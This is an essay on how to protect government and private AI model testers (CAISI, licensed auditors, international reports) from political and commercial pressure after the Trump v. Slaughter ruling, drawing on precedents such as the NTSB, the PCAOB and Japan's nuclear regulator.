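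The Supreme Court's ruling on presidential power over independent agencies may not apply to a body that only runs tests. The majority said an agency uses executive power when it carries out a law "against private parties". A centre that measures a model's hacking ability and publishes the score does not order anyone to do anything. Chief Justice John Roberts also acknowledged that some offices created by Congress may have no executive power, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

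But the justices declined to define executive power. On the same day, they let the governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, keep their protection because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition", which no AI testing centre has. Congress could try to protect a centre's director, but nobody could be confident that the law would survive a lawsuit.

A testing body that could license auditors or block the release of a model would be harder to ignore. But under the ruling, those powers would probably count as executive, and the president could then dismiss the body's leaders at will.

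Congress can still make interference harder in other ways. The Congressional Research Service's suggestions include requiring Senate approval for appointments and a minimum number of members (a quorum) for a commission to act. If a president dismisses most of a testing board's members and tells the rest to withdraw a report, a quorum requirement can prevent them from doing so, but it also prevents them from publishing a new one. The National Labor Relations Board, which rules on disputes between employers and unions, could not decide cases for most of 2025 after Trump dismissed one of its members.

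Another option is to put the testers in an agency of Congress. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) leaves Congress free to set up independent agencies that help it with its own work. Congress created one for technology, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1972. No president could dismiss the office's director, but a new majority in Congress stopped funding the office in 1995, and it closed.

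Official figures can also remain intact when the person responsible for them has no job protection. The head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics saw the employment figures only once they were final, so they were not compromised when Trump dismissed her.

### Secure funding

Testers who depend on an annual budget have to please whoever writes it, but a law can give them another source of income. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) identifies the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board as one model that AI testing could copy.

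Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, to inspect the firms that audit public companies. Public companies and stockbrokers must fund the board through fees, and it can take legal action against those that refuse. Its funding therefore does not depend on an annual vote in Congress, and a company that dislikes its work can't withhold the money.

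The fees have protected the board's income better than they have protected its leaders. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, approves the board's budget and can dismiss its members. In July 2025 the board's chair, Erica Williams, resigned at the request of the commission's chairman. Earlier that year the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and give its work to the commission, but the proposal did not become law.

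Fees can also create pressure. Kalkar and colleagues recommend another model, the fees that drug companies pay the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for reviews. Those fees came with the review deadlines that researchers have linked to safety problems. If AI developers paid for testing on similar terms, they might demand results before a planned launch.

### A duty to publish

If a testing body has a legal duty to publish its results, an official who wants to bury a bad report has to break the law. The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. Congress created the office in 1983 because it did not trust the armed services to test their own weapons. The office sends Congress an annual report and must also put it online.

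In 2026 the office removed its reports from public view. Military Times reported that readers now need a Defense Department identity card to open the collection, which includes material that had been public for years. A department official explained that foreign adversaries could use AI tools to build detailed profiles of the military's weaknesses. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, asking for answers by 26 August.

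The official's worry is reasonable, since an AI model can quickly combine scattered details from hundreds of pages. But Congress imposed the duty, and the department could have asked Congress to change it. Hiding the old reports also does little to stop an adversary who has already copied them.

By then the office had much less to report, because cuts that Hegseth ordered in May 2025 had eliminated about 74% of its staff and nearly 80% of its budget. A duty to publish a report does not guarantee funding for the tests that go into it.

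The legal duty did not keep the reports public, but it strengthened critics' complaints, because Warren and Norcross could say that the department was ignoring it. White House officials broke no such duty when they told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, so Senator Budd's office could only ask them to reconsider.

### Scientific integrity rules

Many agencies have internal rules that forbid officials from suppressing or altering findings and give scientists a way to complain. These rules protect the findings and, to some extent, their publication. In the United States, they rest mostly on presidential orders and agency policies, so a new president can rewrite them.

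Trump signed Executive Order 14303, "Restoring Gold Standard Science", on 23 May 2025, the same day he told the nuclear regulator to reconsider its radiation model. The order requires federal science to meet nine standards, including that it be reproducible, open about its uncertainties, free of conflicts of interest and subject to unbiased peer review. The order also set aside changes that agencies had made to their integrity policies under President Biden. It made a senior appointee in each agency responsible for handling alleged violations, with the power to correct scientific information and refer employees for discipline.

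Supporters see the order as a response to real failures. Researchers in several fields have been unable to reproduce well-known results, and public trust in science has fallen. The order cites a fisheries agency that based restrictions on a worst-case forecast for an endangered whale, although the agency thought the forecast was very likely wrong. A federal appeals court rejected that reasoning in 2023.

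Critics, including thousands of scientists who signed an open letter, agree with most of the nine standards and object mainly to their enforcement. They fear that political appointees will use the standards to discredit findings the appointees dislike. Almost any regulatory finding fails one of the standards in some way. CAISI's hurried assessment of Kimi K3, for example, relied partly on a single benchmark. An appointee who disliked the result could call it insufficiently reproducible but overlook the same weakness in a result that suited the government.

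The order also discourages agencies from relying on "overly precautionary" assumptions unless the law requires them or they are otherwise relevant. This is a judgement about which mistakes are worse, and an elected president has a good claim to make that judgement if agencies apply it to every product. The critics have the better case on enforcement, because the person who decides whether a finding breaks the rules should not answer to people the finding embarrasses. An agency could reduce the risk of biased decisions by giving that job to outside scientists, or by publishing every correction alongside the original text and the reasons for the change.

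### Separation from bodies that promote the industry

Officials whose job is to help an industry grow have a reason to dislike bad news about it, even without bribes or threats. Governments have tried to solve this by moving safety work away from those officials.

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates American plane crashes and other transport accidents. When it began work in 1967, it was attached to the Transportation Department, which also contains the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA then had a legal duty to promote aviation as well as to make it safe. In 1972 the cargo door of a DC-10 airliner blew off over Ontario, and the board recommended that the FAA require changes to the door and the cabin floor. The FAA instead let the manufacturer change the door voluntarily. In March 1974 another DC-10 lost its cargo door near Paris, and all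 346 people on board died.

Congress then took the board out of the department with effect from 1975, declaring that an investigator had to be "totally separate and independent" from other agencies. The board still can't order anyone to act, but the transport secretary has to answer each of its recommendations within 90 days and explain any refusal.

Separating the National Transportation Safety Board from the Department of Transportation would not necessarily have prevented the Paris crash, since the board had already made the right recommendation but the FAA had chosen a weaker remedy. But separation has helped the board to criticise the government. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. A year later the board concluded that the FAA had put a helicopter route too close to the path of landing aircraft. Separation has not made the board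 members' jobs secure, however, since Trump dismissed its vice-chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025.

Japan shows what can happen when the same ministry promotes and regulates an industry. Until 2012 its nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. In 2006 and 2007 the regulator's officials asked power companies to bring supporters to public meetings about nuclear plants. In 2009 the geologist Yukinobu Okamura warned one of the regulator's expert panels that an enormous tsunami had struck the coast near the Fukushima Daiichi plant in the year 869. The regulator did not make the plant's owner, Tepco, build higher defences. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the plant and three reactors melted down.

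A parliamentary inquiry in Japan called the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and Tepco, the plant's operator. The industry ministry both promoted nuclear power and housed its regulator, but this was only part of the problem, because the regulator also depended on the industry for expertise. In 2012 Japan replaced the regulator with a commission attached to the environment ministry, and restricted its staff from moving back to ministries that promote nuclear power. In 2024 the new regulator refused for the first time to let a reactor restart, because of a possible active fault beneath it.

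The US testing centre's position is somewhat like that of Japan's old regulator. It is part of the Commerce Department, whose mission of promoting economic growth may conflict with reporting that an American company's best product is dangerous. Transformer reports that some members of Congress have discussed moving the centre to the Energy, State or Defense Department. Each of these has its own interests. The Defense Department, for example, buys AI models and has quarrelled publicly with Anthropic.

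### The bills to give CAISI a legal basis

CAISI had none of these protections in law when two proposals reached Congress in 2026. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, sponsored H.R. 9363, which would create the centre by statute. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports his argument in January that it was "unhealthy" for every new administration to "spin up a brand-new agency". The White House science director, Michael Kratsios, supported the idea but wanted the centre to focus on technical standards.

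The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), a version from three days before the vote, shows how much protection the sponsors had in mind. Under that text:

- The centre would stay in NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, for five years. The commerce secretary could study whether to move it but would not have to.
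- The secretary would appoint the director, who would have no protection from dismissal.
- Developers would take part voluntarily, and the centre would have no power to regulate them.
- The director could publish an evaluation but would have no duty to.
- The centre could spend up to $20 million a year, if Congress voted the money.

Such a law would have changed some of the events of 2026. The department could not have abolished or renamed the centre on its own authority. The director would have had a right to join any formal interagency process on AI policy convened by the White House, and might have had more influence over the export controls on Anthropic. The centre would also have had to publish a definition of the AI systems it covers, whereas the government classified the threshold in its June executive order.

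But the White House could still have had Collin Burns removed after four days. The director, rather than the national cyber director, would have decided whether to publish. That is an improvement in principle, but a director whom the commerce secretary can dismiss would still find it hard to publish against the administration's wishes.

The bill could also make the public record more one-sided. The centre would need a developer's permission to publish information the developer had provided. It is unclear whether this would cover the centre's own test results on a model a company had lent it. If it did, an American developer could veto an embarrassing report, but the centre would need no permission to report on a Chinese model it had downloaded.

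The centre's funding is another weakness. Its budget of $10 million had not grown since fiscal 2024. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Obernolte thinks it needs closer to $100 million a year. He proposed that figure in committee and then withdrew it. Transformer explains that House rules capped the bill at $20 million. The bill would only authorise the spending, so the centre would still have to ask Congress for the money every year.

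The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan (2026), is the more ambitious proposal. It would move the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. It would authorise $100 million a year for three years and let the centre charge fees to large developers and the auditors it licenses. The centre could spend these fees without another vote in Congress, which would protect it from budget cuts better than H.R. 9363 would. However, the section that creates the centre would expire after three years, so its staff would soon depend on Congress again.

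The sponsors divided the draft into 11 bills. On 17 September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none had reached the House floor. The rules for developers and auditors went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte hoped would get a hearing in November.

### Licensed auditors

Obernolte and Trahan's draft would give much of the checking to independent verification organisations, which are government-licensed private bodies that examine AI systems or their developers. Several states have passed their own laws. Kalkar and colleagues list a voluntary licensing scheme in California, a pilot in Connecticut with up to five organisations, and an Illinois law that requires large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028.

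Private auditors have some protection from politicians because politicians do not employ them. They are more exposed to commercial pressure, since developers now mostly choose their own evaluators, decide what to show them and sometimes pay them. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Kalkar and colleagues report that there are already disputes over what the evaluators may publish.

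Credit ratings show what can go wrong when companies choose and pay their own assessors. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to judge how safe their securities were. A bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another, so an agency that was too strict lost business. Many securities built on risky mortgages received top ratings and then collapsed.

Competition among auditors can distort the results even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a developer's safeguards are borderline, and each of five auditors has an independent 30% chance of judging them adequate. If someone else assigns one auditor at random, the developer has a 30% chance of passing. If the developer can learn all five auditors' likely judgements before hiring one, the chance that at least one would pass it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

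Under Obernolte and Trahan's draft, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million would have to hire a licensed auditor and be audited every six months. The auditor would need to show that it was independent of the industry, and would report to the director of CAISI. But the developer would still choose the auditor, which would give auditors a reason to be lenient. The director's power to revoke an auditor's licence would discourage obvious leniency, but it would also let a director under political pressure threaten an auditor who had found fault with a favoured company or approved an unpopular company's models.

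The director would publish only summaries that combined findings from several audits and left out sensitive details. However, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, state attorneys general could choose to receive the full reports. A president therefore could not easily keep a bad audit secret from the other party, which always controls some states.

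The draft would also require auditors to make a political judgement. They would have to assess whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an "acceptable" level, defined as one at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. These risks include the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. An auditor can estimate the chance of such a disaster, but deciding how many deaths a more productive economy would justify is risk management. The draft would leave part of that decision to a private firm the developer had hired.

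### Separating payment from choice

Kalkar and colleagues want to stop developers from choosing their auditors. They propose that every company whose systems need checking should pay into a common fund. A separate administrator would assign the auditors and pay them from the fund, and auditors could not sell advice to the companies they examine. Each evaluation would produce a public statement of the result and its limits, while the company and the oversight body would receive the full report.

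The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) similarly proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to developers. Industry fees would pay for the work. The federation, a science policy group, argues that a clearinghouse is needed partly because the Slaughter ruling has exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence.

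That argument supports keeping the tests outside the government, but it also counts against a federal clearinghouse. A president who can influence an agency that tests models can also influence one that accredits the testers. Assigning auditors at random from a published list would help, because an official could then favour a company only by changing the list, which outsiders would notice.

The federation's fees would also be optional. A developer with a weak safety record could decline to join, unless customers or insurers insisted on an audit. Kalkar and colleagues would avoid this problem by making payment compulsory, which only a legislature can do.

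| Arrangement | Who pays | Who picks the evaluator | Who may publish | Main pressure left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current private evaluations | Often the developer | The developer | Depends on the agreement | Evaluators want access and repeat business |
| H.R. 9363 | Congress, every year | The government centre does the work, if the developer agrees | The director, but not developers' information without consent | The commerce secretary can replace the director |
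| Great American AI Act (draft) | The developer pays its auditor; Congress and fees support the centre | The developer, from a licensed list | The director, in combined summaries | Repeat business, and political control of licences |
| Common fund (Kalkar and colleagues) | Companies, through compulsory fees | The fund's administrator | A public statement for each evaluation | Control of the administrator and the oversight body |

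No arrangement in the table deals with pressure from evaluators' own careers and friendships. Kalkar and colleagues note that many evaluators share social circles and ideas about risk with the staff of AI companies. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to soften criticism of its models, whoever pays for the audit. A waiting period between the two jobs would help, though it might drive away some of the few people with the right skills.

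Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations that could benefit from a larger market in AI evaluation, so they may be inclined to see a need for one. They acknowledge that they do not know how to measure an evaluator's political or ideological conflicts, and that no institution can guarantee evaluations free of values.

### International reports that make no recommendations

Some bodies try to stay out of politics by describing the evidence without advising anyone what to do. The usual phrase for this approach, "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which has reviewed climate research for governments since 1988.

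The International AI Safety Report follows this approach. Governments proposed it at a summit in Britain in 2023, and the second full edition appeared in February 2026. Its authors control the text. This is a stronger protection than the climate panel has, because governments approve the summary of each climate report line by line. In 2014 they removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by income, though the charts stayed in the full report. But the AI report depends more on a single government, because Britain pays for its secretariat, which is part of AISI.

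The United Nations set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals, and no more than two may come from the same country. The General Assembly's resolution requires them to publish an annual "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary of research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The panel may not consider military uses of AI.

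The AI Safety Report and the UN panel both avoid making recommendations, but both have still been drawn into politics. Time magazine reported that the United States declined to back the second edition of the report. When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against. The panel had not yet published any findings, but the American delegate objected to its existence on the grounds that AI governance was not the UN's business.

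The UN panel's choice to exclude military AI was also political. Members of the public who read its summaries could get a full picture of AI in hospitals but learn almost nothing about AI in weapons.

The AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations, which has probably helped protect its contents. No government is known to have forced a change to its findings. A government that dislikes the report has less to attack, and can accept that AI models help hackers without accepting any particular law. The drawback is that no government has to respond to the report. By contrast, when the National Transportation Safety Board recommends a change to the US transport secretary, the secretary must reply within 90 days.

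### The objection that insulated experts answer to no voter

Every protection described here makes it harder for elected officials to control people who use public power. The majority in the Slaughter case thought this was a reason to remove one of these protections. In a passage quoted by Texas Standard, the justices argued that dismissal keeps officials "accountable to the President, and the President to the people". If a testing centre's caution keeps a useful model off the market for a year, voters cannot remove the centre's scientists, and a strong enough statute would prevent elected officials from removing them too.

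The objection that protecting testers weakens voters' control over policy is sound when experts make the decision, as the US centre's staff would if they could ban a model. It is much weaker when experts only report what they found. Voters lose no control over policy if the president is prevented from changing a reported test result from 3 successes in 10 attempts to 1.

Letting officials override testers openly answers most of the objection. The testers publish their finding, and an elected official or someone who answers to one makes the decision. An official who goes against the testers' advice has to say so and give reasons, as the health secretary did in 2011 when she overruled the FDA on emergency contraception. The finding stays public, and voters who dislike the decision know whom to blame. The EU's food safety system similarly lets politicians depart from a published scientific opinion.

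This arrangement is also compatible with the Slaughter ruling, because Congress would regulate only the procedure, while the president would still make the decision and could still dismiss officials. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court has never questioned the general procedural rules that Congress sets for agencies.

An open override has three requirements that are easy to neglect. First, the finding has to come out before the decision, or at least on a fixed date, so that an official cannot dismiss the testers or rewrite the report first. Second, officials need a say in the test's value choices, such as how cautious to be about doubtful results. They can set these openly before testing starts, as the Codex food standards rule recommends. Third, testers need a way to report findings that are too dangerous to publish in full. They could publish the overall result and the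 threshold, and give the details of the attack to a bipartisan congressional committee.

Few voters will read a report on a simulated cyberattack, so an official can often override it without much political damage. But journalists, rival politicians and judges do read such reports, and a judge later relied on the FDA's published finding when he ruled against the health secretary.

The accountability objection is stronger against private auditors than against government testers. Voters can remove a president who appoints a bad director of the government's testing centre, but they have no comparable power over an auditing firm. Under Obernolte and Trahan's draft, such a firm would judge whether a model's benefits outweigh a risk of mass death. Congress could correct this by setting the acceptable level of risk itself, or by requiring a named official to set it publicly. The auditor would then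 report whether the developer had met that level, and people who thought it too high or too low could complain to someone they had elected.
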